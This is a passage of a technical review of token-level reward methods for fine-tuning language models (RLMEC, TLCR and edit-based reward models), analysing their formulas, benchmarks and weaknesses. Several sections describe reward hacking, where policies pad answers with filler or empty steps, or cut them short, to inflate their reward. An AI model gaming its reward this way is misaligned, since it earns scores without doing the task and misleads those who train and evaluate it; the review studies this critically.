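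After "14 + 3 =", both arithmetic and the habit of copying raise the rewriter's probability for "17", while the correct solution in its input raises the probability for "11". If the correct solution has the stronger effect, "17" gets −0.1, and the policy learns to avoid the true result of a sum. If copying has the stronger effect, "17" gets 0 and the penalty stays on the step that caused the error. The formula allows either outcome, and it does not use the location of the first wrong step to decide between them.

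The rewriter was trained to continue Claude 2's corrected solutions, so the text before each token it had to predict was free of the policy's mistakes. When it scores the policy's answer, every token after the first mistake follows a kind of text it never had to continue in this training. Its probabilities should therefore be most reliable up to and including the first mistake, and less reliable afterwards.

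Later work on *self-distillation* gives some indirect evidence on this point. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses neither an outside teacher nor a rewriter. The same model serves as the student, which is given only the problem, and as the teacher, which is also given the correct solution. The student writes an answer, and at each position both assign a probability to every possible next token, given the student's text so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher is prompted for a new solution rather than a minimal edit, but as in RLMEC, a model given the solution evaluates tokens that follow the policy's own mistakes.

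*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether a teacher that can see the solution makes better choices than the student after an error. For each of three model sizes, it used about 150 partial answers that already contained a verified error. Either the student or the teacher chose how to continue, and the model then completed each chosen continuation four times.

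| Model size (parameters) | Success when the student selected | Success when the teacher with the solution selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| 4 billion | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| 8 billion | 80.5% | 79.3% |

Only the smallest model benefited reliably from the solution. The larger ones recovered from most errors without it, so it had less room to help. These teachers were not trained to correct answers, so RLMEC's rewriter may do better. But giving a model the solution is evidently not enough to make its token scores useful after a mistake.

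### Training the policy

RLMEC trains the policy on the sum of two objectives. One uses the token rewards in a simplified form of PPO, and its gradient is

Σ r(t) × R(t) × ∇ log π(t), with r(t) = π(t) / π_ref(t),

where π(t) is the policy's current probability for the token and π_ref(t) is the probability under the starting model, which wrote the answers.

RLMEC has no value model and no advantages, so it credits each token only with its own reward, whereas the usual PPO that Xu and colleagues describe also passes rewards back to earlier tokens. If an early choice of method makes a later mistake likely, RLMEC penalizes the mistake, but it penalizes the choice of method only if the rewriter gives that choice a low score too. Omitting the value model saves memory and removes its prediction errors, but it makes the policy depend entirely on the rewriter for credit assignment.

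Chen and colleagues limit the updates by replacing r(t) × R(t) with the smaller of r(t) × R(t) and clip(r(t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × R(t). They set ε to 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and 0.4 for the larger one. PPO applies the same expression to the objective before taking the gradient, but RLMEC applies it to the multiplier in front of the gradient, which changes how penalties work. For example, if a token has a reward of −0.1 and its probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.02, r is 0.2. With ε at 0.4, ordinary PPO would no longer push this token down. RLMEC's multiplier is the smaller of −0.02 and −0.06, so the penalty stays at −0.06 however improbable the token becomes.

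The other objective, the *imitation term*, trains the policy to write corrected answers. The rewriter corrects a wrong answer from the policy, and a program finds the changed tokens by edit distance. Fine-tuning then minimises

L = − Σ W(t) × log π(t)

over the tokens of the corrected answer. The weight W(t) is γ for tokens that the rewriter inserted or used as replacements, and φ × γ for the rest, where φ reduces the weight of the unchanged text. With γ at 1 and φ at 0, this would be exactly the part of FIGA's loss that makes the teacher's tokens more probable.

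In the waiter problem, a minimal correction might read 12 − 15 = −3, then 14 − 3 = 11, with 11 as the final answer. The minus signs and the two 11s would get the full weight. The policy learns to write "11" after "14 − 3 =", where it is correct. The imitation term avoids the difficulty with tokens after the first mistake because each correction follows text that the rewriter has already corrected.

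### Results

Chen and colleagues trained the question-answering policies on about 15,700 questions from ECQA (commonsense questions) and QASC (school science). They tested these policies on both collections and on two that the policies had not trained on, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy. They trained the mathematics policies on 118,088 problems from MathInstruct and tested them on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), SVAMP (short word problems) and the mathematics questions in MMLU. The mathematics policies had not trained on SVAMP or the MMLU questions.

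The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over the four tests in each subject. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains the policy on the best of its own answers, and two versions of this method also use corrected answers.

| Method | 7B, questions | 7B, mathematics | 13B, questions | 13B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.89 | 36.95 | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| More supervised fine-tuning | 58.80 | 36.75 | 64.92 | 42.19 |
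| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 60.81 | 36.94 | 65.31 | 41.30 |
| The same, with Claude 2's corrections | 60.76 | 37.62 | 66.05 | 43.13 |
| The same, with the rewriter's corrections | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.30 | 42.96 |
| Direct preference optimization | 60.42 | 24.49 | 66.43 | 30.11 |
| PPO, no value model | 55.69 | 35.78 | 64.61 | 40.86 |
| PPO with a value model | 58.58 | 36.36 | | |
| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

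RLMEC has the highest average in every column. It improves on the starting model by 3.2 and 3.9 points in question answering and by 1.3 and 3.3 points in mathematics. Both forms of PPO make the policy slightly worse, possibly because the runs were poor, so RLMEC's lead of several points over them is little evidence about token rewards.

Fine-tuning on the rewriter's corrections is a stronger baseline, since it uses the same correct solutions and the same rewriter. RLMEC beats it by 1.3 and 2.3 points in question answering. In mathematics, RLMEC leads by 1.4 points with the larger policy and only 0.1 with the smaller. Chen and colleagues report single scores without margins of error. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of problems alone.

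Most of the smaller policy's gain in mathematics came on the tests it hadn't trained for. Its score rose from 47.8 to 49.6 on SVAMP and from 38.5 to 41.0 on MMLU, but only from 51.0 to 51.2 on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that concentrating on mistakes prevents overfitting. They also found that after RLMEC training, the first error in a solution tended to come closer to the end, while other methods shifted it irregularly. On the waiter problem, the policy trained with RLMEC added the 14 new customers and then subtracted the 15, which gave 11. Policies trained with rejection sampling or PPO repeated the mistake 12 − 15 = 3.

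When Chen and colleagues removed the imitation term and trained the larger policy with token rewards alone, its GSM8K score fell from 58.15 to 7.35.

| Test (13B policy) | Starting model | RLMEC | RLMEC without the imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.12 | 79.49 | 74.34 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.46 | 65.19 | 61.32 |
| GSM8K | 56.63 | 58.15 | 7.35 |
| MMLU mathematics | 41.27 | 45.07 | 20.12 |

By comparison, removing the token-level supervision and keeping everything else changes each of these scores by less than one point.

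Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the search space, which makes it hard for a policy that learns only from rewards on its own tokens to find correct solutions to hard problems. That would explain a lack of progress but not the loss of skills the policy already had, since a policy that found nothing new should have stayed near 56.63 on GSM8K. The MMLU score of 20.12 is below the level of guessing, so the policy probably often failed to give a usable answer.

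Unrestricted penalties did harm in FIGA, which suggests another explanation. RLMEC has no rule against penalising improbable tokens, and the penalties in its formula never fade. Each one is small, at most −0.1, but a long solution may collect many of them, especially if the rewriter also penalises what follows the first mistake. Solutions in mathematics tend to be longer than answers to commonsense questions, which would fit the much smaller losses on ECQA and ARC-Easy. This is a guess, because the experiments do not separate the penalties in wrong answers from the rewards in right ones. Whatever the cause, the token rewards could not train a mathematics policy without a second objective that supplied good text to imitate.

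### The rewriter, its teacher and its size

On the question-answering tasks, the 7-billion-parameter rewriter's corrections were about as accurate as Claude 2's and stayed slightly closer to the policy's text. Both models changed that text far less than replacing it with the reference solution would have. Chen and colleagues conclude that smaller models can learn the rewriting task easily. The fine-tuning results support this, since training on the rewriter's corrections did slightly better than training on Claude 2's in three of the four columns above and slightly worse in the fourth.

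The accuracy figure needs care because both models were given the correct solution, so either could copy the right final answer without identifying where the policy went wrong. A rewriter could change "B" to "C" and leave a faulty explanation in place. The comparison also covers the corrected texts, while the rewards come from the probabilities the rewriter assigns to the policy's original text. A better check would compare those probabilities with errors that people had marked token by token.

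Making the rewriter larger did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues combined both sizes of rewriter with both sizes of policy.

| Rewriter | 7B policy, questions | 7B policy, mathematics | 13B policy, questions | 13B policy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.12 | 38.23 | 66.40 | 43.74 |
| 13B | 61.32 | 37.46 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

Each policy did best with a rewriter of its own size, made from the same starting model. The smaller policy scored about 0.8 points lower in both subjects when it was trained with the larger rewriter. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the same-size rewriter did better in all four comparisons.

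Chen and colleagues attribute this to the similar probability distributions of models that share an origin. A low probability from the rewriter can mean that a token is wrong or merely that the rewriter would have phrased things differently. A rewriter that began as a copy of the policy phrases things similarly, so differences of style should affect its scores less. If this is right, a stronger scoring model detects errors better, but its scores also contain more noise from style, which can cancel the benefit.

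### The need for a correct solution

The rewriter is given the correct solution whenever it scores or corrects an answer. RLMEC therefore needs a worked solution for every training question, including the many that are never sent to Claude 2, though the trained policy needs none to answer new questions. This requirement restricts the method to subjects such as mathematics and science, where collections of worked solutions exist. Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer, so the method would not work for them unless someone first supplied a good answer, as FIGA's datasets did. Chen and colleagues name general alignment and reducing false statements as uses they had not tested.

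A scoring model that is given the solution can also misjudge good reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, notes that a teacher given the answer writes without hesitation, while a student without it may need to try a method, doubt it and go back. A rewriter trained only on clean corrected solutions might give low probabilities to such passages, even when they would have led the policy out of an error. The review ranks help to the teacher as riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student becomes more likely to memorise than to learn. By that ranking, a full worked solution is among the riskier choices. RLMEC's policies wrote short solutions with little backtracking, so this was probably less of a problem for them than for later models that reason at length.

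The content of the solution may not account for all of the benefit either. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave the teacher the full solution, only the correct final answer, or the worked solution to an unrelated problem. Averaged over five model settings, training went better with the unrelated solution than with the correct final answer. An unrelated solution cannot reveal which of the student's steps are wrong, so part of the benefit must have another source, perhaps the example of a well-written solution. RLMEC has no equivalent test. Scoring the policy's answers with the solutions shuffled among the questions would show how much RLMEC's rewards depend on finding the actual mistakes.

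## TLCR: graded rewards from a token classifier

TLCR (Token-Level Continuous Reward) trains a classifier to grade the tokens of any new answer. The teacher edits answers from an existing human preference dataset, and the classifier learns from those edits. Unlike RLMEC, TLCR doesn't need worked solutions. Eunseop Yoon, Hee Suk Yoon and colleagues at the Korean institute KAIST, the company Kakao Brain and two other universities published *TLCR* in 2024.

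### From preference pairs to a classifier

For each preference pair, the teacher, gpt-4-0125-preview, receives the prompt, the rejected response as the original and the chosen response as the reference answer. It reasons about why people preferred the chosen response, then edits the rejected one as little as possible to bring it closer to what they wanted.

Yoon and colleagues show the teacher the chosen response because "good human preference" is hard to define in an instruction. This lets the method handle requests with no single correct answer. It also means the teacher has to justify whatever choice the labeller made, even a careless one. If these labellers disagreed as often as InstructGPT's did, some edits will change a response in ways other readers would dislike.

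A program then labels the tokens of the rejected and the revised response by edit distance, as in the aspirin example. The chosen response gets no labels. The classifier, which starts as a copy of Llama-2-7B, learns to output a probability D that a token is positive. Training minimises

L = −p log D − (1 − p) log(1 − D),

where p is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one. For a neutral token the loss is lowest at D = 0.5, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.20 at D = 0.9. Neutral tokens therefore pull the classifier towards the middle, whereas in FIGA they have no effect on the loss.

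During reinforcement learning, each token's reward is

r = 2D − 1,

which stretches the probability to a scale from −1 to 1. For comparison, Yoon and colleagues also built a version with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, in which a token counts as neutral if neither class reaches a probability of 0.6.

| Classifier's probability that the token is positive | Graded reward | Fixed reward |
|---|---|---|
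| 0.9 | 0.8 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |

The two versions differ most near the cut-off. Tokens at 0.59 and 0.61 get graded rewards of 0.18 and 0.22, but fixed rewards of 0 and 1.

The loss is lowest when a token's reward equals its share of positive labels minus its share of negative ones in similar contexts. For example, if a token was positive 30% of the time, negative 10% and neutral 60%, the ideal D is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, which gives a reward of 0.2. The reward therefore reflects how consistently the teacher added or removed the token, not how serious the fault is. A misspelling that the teacher always corrects would get −1, while a dangerous dose that it corrects half the time and otherwise leaves alone would get −0.5.

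### Scoring without a reference answer

The classifier takes the prompt, the answer so far and the token to be graded. It needs no reference answer, so it can score whatever the policy has just written. Unlike in FIGA and RLMEC, the policy keeps writing new answers as it changes, so the classifier can still penalize new kinds of mistakes.

But the classifier has no reference answer, so it has to rely on facts stored in its parameters. Yoon and colleagues show its scores for answers to the question of who runs Mars Inc. It marked "Elon Musk" as negative. In an answer that began "Since 2008, it has been Grant F. Reid", it marked the "08" as negative, because the year was wrong, and the tokens after it as positive. To do this, a classifier needs some information about who runs Mars and since when. The teacher could get the correct name from the chosen response, but a model with 7 billion parameters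 will lack many such facts. When it lacks them, the best it can do is give scores near 0.5, and it may reward a plausible falsehood.

It also wrongly penalised "samoosa". Yoon and colleagues attributed the penalty to an apparent spelling error, but the spelling is common in South Africa.

The classifier also grades each token before the rest of the answer exists. The teacher changed "two" in "Take two aspirin every hour" after reading the whole sentence. When the classifier reaches "two", the answer could still continue with "every six hours", so its score has to average over the likely continuations. It can penalise "hour" with more confidence, because the dose is already in the text.

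On a held-out test set, the classifier predicted the token labels with 81.4% accuracy. This figure measures agreement with GPT-4, whose edits produced the labels. Yoon and colleagues take it as confirmation that the classifier mirrors human preferences at the token level, but people chose between whole answers and never marked individual tokens. The accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how common each label was. If three quarters of the tokens were neutral, a program that called every token neutral would score 75%.

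### Training and results

Yoon and colleagues used *full-hh-rlhf*, a collection of about 112,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used 20% for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. If the teacher edited every response in the reward-model share, it wrote about 45,000 revisions. The policy was also Llama-2-7B. They ran every experiment with three random seeds and reported the averages but not the spread.

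The table shows results on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and GPT-4 picks the better of two answers to each. Direct preference optimization learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. ReMax is a simpler method related to PPO that also uses one score per answer.

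| Method | MT-Bench, first turn | Second turn | Overall | How often GPT-4 preferred TLCR on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.78 | 3.01 | 3.90 | 84.89% |
| Direct preference optimization | 5.10 | 3.56 | 4.33 | 80.12% |
| FIGA | 5.11 | 3.57 | 4.35 | 77.31% |
| PPO, one score per answer | 5.29 | 4.08 | 4.68 | 77.19% |
| ReMax | 5.66 | 3.86 | 4.76 | 66.65% |
| TLCR, fixed rewards | 5.47 | 4.30 | 4.89 | 60.76% |
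| TLCR, graded rewards | 5.71 | 4.38 | 5.04 | |

TLCR leads on both benchmarks. It also beats a PPO baseline trained on GPT-4's edited pairs, a baseline that does worse than ordinary PPO. On MT-Bench, the version with graded rewards scores only 0.15 higher than the version with fixed rewards, a small difference for 80 questions. AlpacaEval gives firmer evidence for grading because it has 805 questions. The standard error of a 60.76% win rate is then about 1.7 points, so GPT-4's preference for the graded version is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

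The size of TLCR's lead also depends on the baseline. ReMax, which gets one score per answer, comes within 0.05 of TLCR on the first turn of MT-Bench, and GPT-4 preferred TLCR over ReMax less often than over PPO. Some of TLCR's lead over PPO may therefore come from PPO using a single score less effectively than ReMax does.

Five people with good English also read answers to 100 prompts from the dataset's test set. For each prompt, they picked the best of four answers, one each from supervised fine-tuning, ordinary PPO and the two versions of TLCR. Graded TLCR received 45.23% of the votes, while an even split would be 25%. That is a clear lead, but we can't tell from a four-way vote how often people would prefer TLCR to PPO in a direct comparison.

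Yoon and colleagues also scored the answers with the whole-answer reward model that PPO had trained against. PPO's answers averaged 4.28 and TLCR's 4.13, although TLCR never trained on that score. The version with fixed rewards averaged only 3.04. This comparison supports graded rewards and doesn't rely on GPT-4 as a judge.

Length could account for part of these results. When asked for cool music from the 1920s, the fine-tuned model wrote 28 words, PPO wrote 55, and TLCR wrote about 160 before breaking off mid-sentence. This is a single example, and FIGA's answer was about as long as TLCR's. But *ODIN* (2024) warns that human and model judges can prefer a well-formatted, wordy answer even when it is less helpful. AlpacaEval now has a length-corrected version, described in *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), but the win rates in *TLCR* are uncorrected.

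### Only rewards or only penalties

When Yoon and colleagues removed the negative rewards in a *TLCR* experiment, the policy's answers grew longer. When they removed the positive rewards instead, the answers grew shorter. In both cases the policy drifted far from its starting point, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose sharply. Yoon and colleagues describe this as *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

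PPO maximises the sum of the rewards over an answer, so length alone can change the score. If every token gets 0.2, an answer of 100 tokens scores 20 and one of 200 tokens scores 40, so the policy can double its reward without improving the text. With penalties alone, 100 tokens at −0.2 score −20 and 50 tokens score −10. The best possible score is then 0, for an answer that stops immediately.

Without penalties, the classifier's errors can add up to a positive reward for filler text. Suppose the filler's tokens alternate between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their graded rewards are 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel out. If the negative rewards are dropped, 200 tokens of this filler receive a total reward of 20.

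The drift penalty described earlier only slows this down. Yoon and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a token's reward of 0.2 exceeds the penalty until the policy gives the token about 7.4 times its starting probability.

When token rewards can be positive or negative, extra text raises the total only if its average reward is above zero. This deters crude padding. For example, when an answer listed the first ten prime numbers four times, the classifier gave the first list positive scores and the repetitions negative ones. But a fluent extra paragraph may well average above zero. Ordinary PPO answers scored 17.0 on the graded token reward, which is presumably a total, since no token can score more than 1. If so, ordinary text gets a positive reward on average, and the full method also rewards longer answers to some extent.

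Whole-answer rewards can also favour longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the problem mainly to reward models that learn a length bias from preference data. Summing token rewards adds a separate cause, which would remain even if the classifier had no such bias.

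The same thing happens when reward models grade the steps of a mathematical solution. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems. They rewarded correct answers and added a score between 0 and 1 for each reasoning step. The policy learned to write many short, empty steps, some just a single word or emoji, and it solved fewer problems than a policy rewarded only for correct answers. In one solution, these steps brought the total reward to 146.42.

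Some of that padding did score low. A step consisting of the word "nothing" scored 0.13, but adding it still raised the total because the score was above zero. On TLCR's scale the same score would become −0.74, and the step would lower the total. Rescaling would not have solved the problem, though, because the scorer gave 0.98 to an opening step that said only "Understand pattern".

Answers can also shrink in mathematics. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some policies exploit their reward models by writing extremely few steps, and others by writing many correct but unnecessary ones.

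### Reward shaping and the best policy

Reinforcement learning researchers knew about this problem long before they trained language models. Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*. In a lecture, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which two researchers taught a program to ride a simulated bicycle. Because they rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, it rode in circles around the starting point.

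In Klassen's simplified version of the case, each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. A rider who keeps going back and forth can collect more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. TLCR without its penalties gives a model the same kind of incentive to generate extra tokens.

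Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The addition must have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the situation before an action, s′ the situation after it, γ the discount on later rewards, and Φ, the *potential*, any function that assigns a number to each situation. A learner receives the rise in potential when it makes progress and pays it back when it retreats. In the bicycle example, let the potential rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A move forward then gains 3 and a move back loses 3, so a round trip costs 2, as it did before the designer added anything. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, puts the result in terms of cycles: no loop through a series of situations can yield a net gain. Ng and colleagues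 also proved that the form is necessary. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, any other change may make a worse policy come out best, unless one knows more about the task.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The potential of a finished answer must be 0 when γ is 1. The potentials in this example are invented.

| Situation | Potential | Added reward |
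|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.5 | |
| After the first token | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| After the second token | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| After the third token | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| After the token that ends the answer | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | | −0.5 |

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is always minus the potential of the prompt, regardless of the answer's length or tokens. The added rewards therefore change when the policy gets feedback, but not how finished answers rank.

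TLCR's rewards fail this condition at the end of the answer. If the potential is the running total of rewards, each token's reward is a difference of potentials, as the formula requires. But the final token would also have to bring the potential back to 0, by subtracting 20 from the shorter answer's total and 40 from the longer one's. TLCR does not do this, so the longer answer keeps its advantage.

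This is not a mistake in TLCR, because the theorem concerns rewards added to an original reward, and TLCR's token rewards replace the score for the whole answer. With the repayment included, every answer to a prompt would earn the same total, and the policy would have nothing to learn. But TLCR does lack the theorem's guarantee that adding a properly shaped reward to a trusted score leaves the best policy unchanged. Apart from the drift penalty, the best policy in TLCR is by definition the one that earns the most reward from the classifier.

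A safer design would keep a score for the whole answer and use token rewards only for potential-based shaping. Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the reward a learner can still expect from its current situation. PPO's value model already estimates something very similar. But Wiewiora proved for Q-learning, an older algorithm, that shaping with a potential has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates. It can speed up learning, but it cannot change which answers are best. TLCR is meant to change which answers are best, by adding the teacher's judgement of what to keep and what to replace.

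Work on mathematical reasoning offers looser remedies. Gao and colleagues tried one called Clip, which subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets anything above zero to zero. With a threshold of 0.7, steps scoring 0.95 and 0.2 get 0 and −0.5. This leaves only penalties, as when TLCR's answers shrank, but the policy also earns a reward for a correct solution, which it cannot get by writing nothing. They also tried Delta, which uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that most of the sum cancels, much as it does in the table above. Both methods made training more stable. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, which does not grow when the policy adds more steps.

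Tests by Gao and colleagues suggest that dividing TLCR's total reward by the number of tokens, which seems the easiest fix, would not be enough to stop padding from raising the score. Division gives a total of 40 over 200 tokens the same score as 20 over 100. But when Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution often enough, a length-normalised score rated the padded version above the original.

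### What a fixed classifier misses

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a 7-billion-parameter model and used only one dataset, which they split among all three stages of training. They also describe the classifier as biased, because it is unclear what counts as a good human preference, and suggest training with several objectives, such as separate rewards for safety and helpfulness.

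They also point out that the classifier learns from a fixed set of answers, which may differ from those the policy produces during training. Its scores may become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from that set. This makes the incentive towards length more dangerous, because if some kind of filler scores well, the policy will produce more of it, and the classifier never gets corrected examples. Yoon and colleagues propose updating the classifier and the policy in turns. Each round would then need new edits from the teacher, and each new answer would need a better response to guide its edits.

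## Minimal edits as preference pairs for a token reward model

TLCR requires a preferred response to guide each edit and a program to turn the edit into labels. Xu and colleagues, at UCLA and Amazon, use neither. They give their teacher model, Claude 2, only the question and the less preferred answer, and its edited version becomes the preferred answer in a new preference pair. They train a reward model on these pairs to score every token, without labels for individual tokens.

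The less preferred answers come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built for inexpensive research on training from feedback. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B writes two answers to each of 10,000 instructions, and larger language models, instead of people, choose between them. Xu and colleagues discard the chosen answer and have Claude 2 edit the rejected one, so they train on as many pairs as the ordinary method. Their prompt asks for minimal changes that make the response more helpful but includes no reference answer, so Claude 2 has to use its own knowledge to find the faults.

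In one example, an answer names oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The edit correctly replaces iron with aluminum and rewrites the later sentence about iron to match. It leaves the misspellings "minermal" and "ricks" unchanged.

### The loss

The reward model gives token t a score r(t), which depends on the prompt and on the answer up to that token. The score of an answer with T tokens is the average,

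R = (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)) / T.

Training puts these averages into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises

L = −log σ(R(edit) − R(original)).

To see what this does to single tokens, let the edit have Tₑ tokens and the original Tₒ. Suppose that every token Claude 2 kept has the same reward in both texts. Let K be the total reward of the kept tokens, A that of the added tokens and D that of the deleted ones, counting a replacement as a deletion and an addition. Then

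R(edit) − R(original) = (1/Tₑ − 1/Tₒ) × K + A/Tₑ − D/Tₒ.

If both texts have the same length T, the first term is zero and the difference is (A − D)/T. The loss then raises the rewards of added tokens, lowers those of deleted tokens and leaves the kept ones alone, much as edit labels would. But the full loss depends only on the two averages, so computing it doesn't require an edit distance.

Xu and colleagues use the equal-length form to explain why their method should work. They admit they have no rigorous proof that it distributes the reward effectively.

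### When the lengths differ

Suppose the edit has 20 tokens and the original has 25. They share 18 tokens with a reward of 0.5 each, and all other tokens have a reward of 0.

| | Edit | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Kept tokens | 18 × 0.5 = 9 | 18 × 0.5 = 9 |
| Other tokens | 2 × 0 = 0 | 7 × 0 = 0 |
| Average | 9 / 20 = 0.45 | 9 / 25 = 0.36 |

The edit leads by 0.09, although the reward model rates the text Claude 2 added and the text it deleted as equal in quality. The edit leads only because it is shorter, so the same 9 points are divided by a smaller number. This lead gives the edit only a 52% chance of being preferred. If the lengths were swapped, the edit would trail by 0.09.

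The lead would disappear if the other tokens also had a reward of 0.5, because both averages would then be 0.5. So the length term favours deleting any token that scores below the answer's average, even a harmless one, but it does not favour short answers in general.

In practice the edits seem to run the other way. All four that Xu and colleagues print are longer than the originals, and an explanation of machine learning grew from 89 words to 138. When an edit only adds text, the difference in score simplifies to

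R(edit) − R(original) = (share of the edit that is new) × (average reward of the new tokens − average reward of the original).

Training therefore pushes the reward for new text up and the reward for old text down. The words that Claude 2 kept in the machine learning answer were supposed to be neutral, but if we treat words as tokens, the reward for each of them is pushed down about 55% as hard as the reward for each new word is pushed up.

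Preference pairs can penalize a missing warning, because the original loses to the version that includes it. Labelling the original by edit distance gave no token a negative label in this case. However, the penalty from a preference pair is spread over all the tokens the policy wrote.

### What the average leaves open

Many different sets of token rewards have the same average. Before the first change, the two texts are identical, so the reward model must give each token the same reward in both. After it, even a kept token follows different text, so its reward can differ. The reward model could put the entire difference on the last token of each answer and reach the same loss, which would again amount to scoring the whole answer. Xu and colleagues say that kept tokens should ideally keep a consistent reward, but the loss doesn't require this.

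Averaging may even encourage the reward model to spread the difference in reward over many tokens. Suppose Claude 2 replaces one token in an answer of 100. For the edited answer's average reward to be 2 higher, which gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, the new token has to score 200 more than the old one if all the other rewards stay fixed. If the rewards of the 80 tokens that follow can change too, a difference of about 2.5 on each is enough. Spreading the difference is probably easier for a network to learn, but it penalises the wrong token hardly more than the ones after it. Xu and colleagues do not check the token scores against errors marked by people, so it is unclear how often this happens.

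As with whole-answer scores, the loss also does not fix the zero point. This matters more for token rewards, because PPO adds them up. Depending on where the zero falls, the policy may gain by writing more, as it did when TLCR's negative rewards were removed, or by stopping early, as it did when the positive ones were removed. Xu and colleagues describe no step that sets the zero. The token rewards they print also lack the drift penalty of standard PPO, though this may only be a simplification.

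### Does every edit improve the answer?

The method assumes that Claude 2's edits improve the answer. The prompt always asks for changes and supplies the opening words of the reply, which announce an attempt at improvement, so Claude 2 had no way to decline. If an answer was already sound, any edit still became a preference for the new version.

This may have happened often. Dubois and colleagues reverse 25% of the simulated choices in AlpacaFarm's training data to imitate the inconsistency of human judges. If Xu and colleagues used those choices, many of their "less preferred" answers were the better of the two. AlpacaFarm also includes real human choices, and Xu and colleagues don't specify which they used.

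The printed edits vary in quality. The correction about aluminum is a clear improvement. Claude 2 changed "real or fake" to "real or artificially generated" in an explanation of generative adversarial networks, in which one model is trained to distinguish real data from another model's imitations. "Fake" is the usual term in that field and does no harm, though Xu and colleagues explain that some words may cause safety issues. Claude 2 also added a closing sentence on "higher quality synthesized data" that explains nothing new.

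A third task was to rephrase the saying that it is better to have loved and lost than never to have loved at all. The original answer described having a flame "and lost it". The edit changed this to "and been singed", which reads more smoothly but drops the loss that the saying is about. Whether the edit is better is a matter of taste, but the reward model is trained as though it were definitely better.

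Four examples are too few to show how common such edits are. Blind comparisons of a few hundred edits with their originals would have given an estimate, but Xu and colleagues report no such comparisons.

### Win rates in AlpacaFarm

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and had Claude compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

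| Policy | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| PPO with edited pairs and one score per answer | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| PPO with edited pairs and token rewards | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

The full method scores 5.1 points higher than standard PPO, and using the edited pairs without token rewards accounts for 4.7 of those points. If the margins are standard errors and the runs are independent, the 5.1-point lead is about twice the standard error of the difference. This suggests a real improvement, but a second training run could easily shrink the lead.

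It is also unclear who judged the baseline's answers. Xu and colleagues credit the baseline result to Dubois and colleagues, who report 46.8% for PPO and used 13 simulated judges built on OpenAI models. Xu and colleagues give a slightly different figure, which may mean that Claude judged the answers again. If not, the 5.1-point difference is between win rates from different judges, and changing the judge can move a win rate by more than that. In Dubois and colleagues' results, ChatGPT beat Davinci003 in 61.4% of cases according to the simulated judges and 52.9% according to people.

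Length is another possible explanation. PPO more than doubled the average length of answers in AlpacaFarm. Stanford CRFM's announcement of the simulator, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), warns that higher win rates may partly reflect a preference for style rather than correctness. A reward model trained on edits that mostly add detail could strengthen the tendency toward longer answers. Xu and colleagues do not report how long their policies' answers were.

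### Reward model accuracy

To explain the higher win rate, Xu and colleagues measured how often each reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score. The model trained on edited pairs did so 85.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the model trained on the original pairs. They call the test data only "the evaluation set" and don't say whether its pairs were edited or original.

The reward model's 85.2% accuracy almost certainly comes from edited pairs, because a model could hardly score that high on the original pairs. If a quarter of the choices in the test are reversed at random, a model that correctly predicts every choice as it was before any reversal scores only 75%. Even without the reversals, a single verdict from the simulated judges agreed with the majority of three others only about 74% of the time, and one person agreed with the majority of three other people in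 66% of cases.

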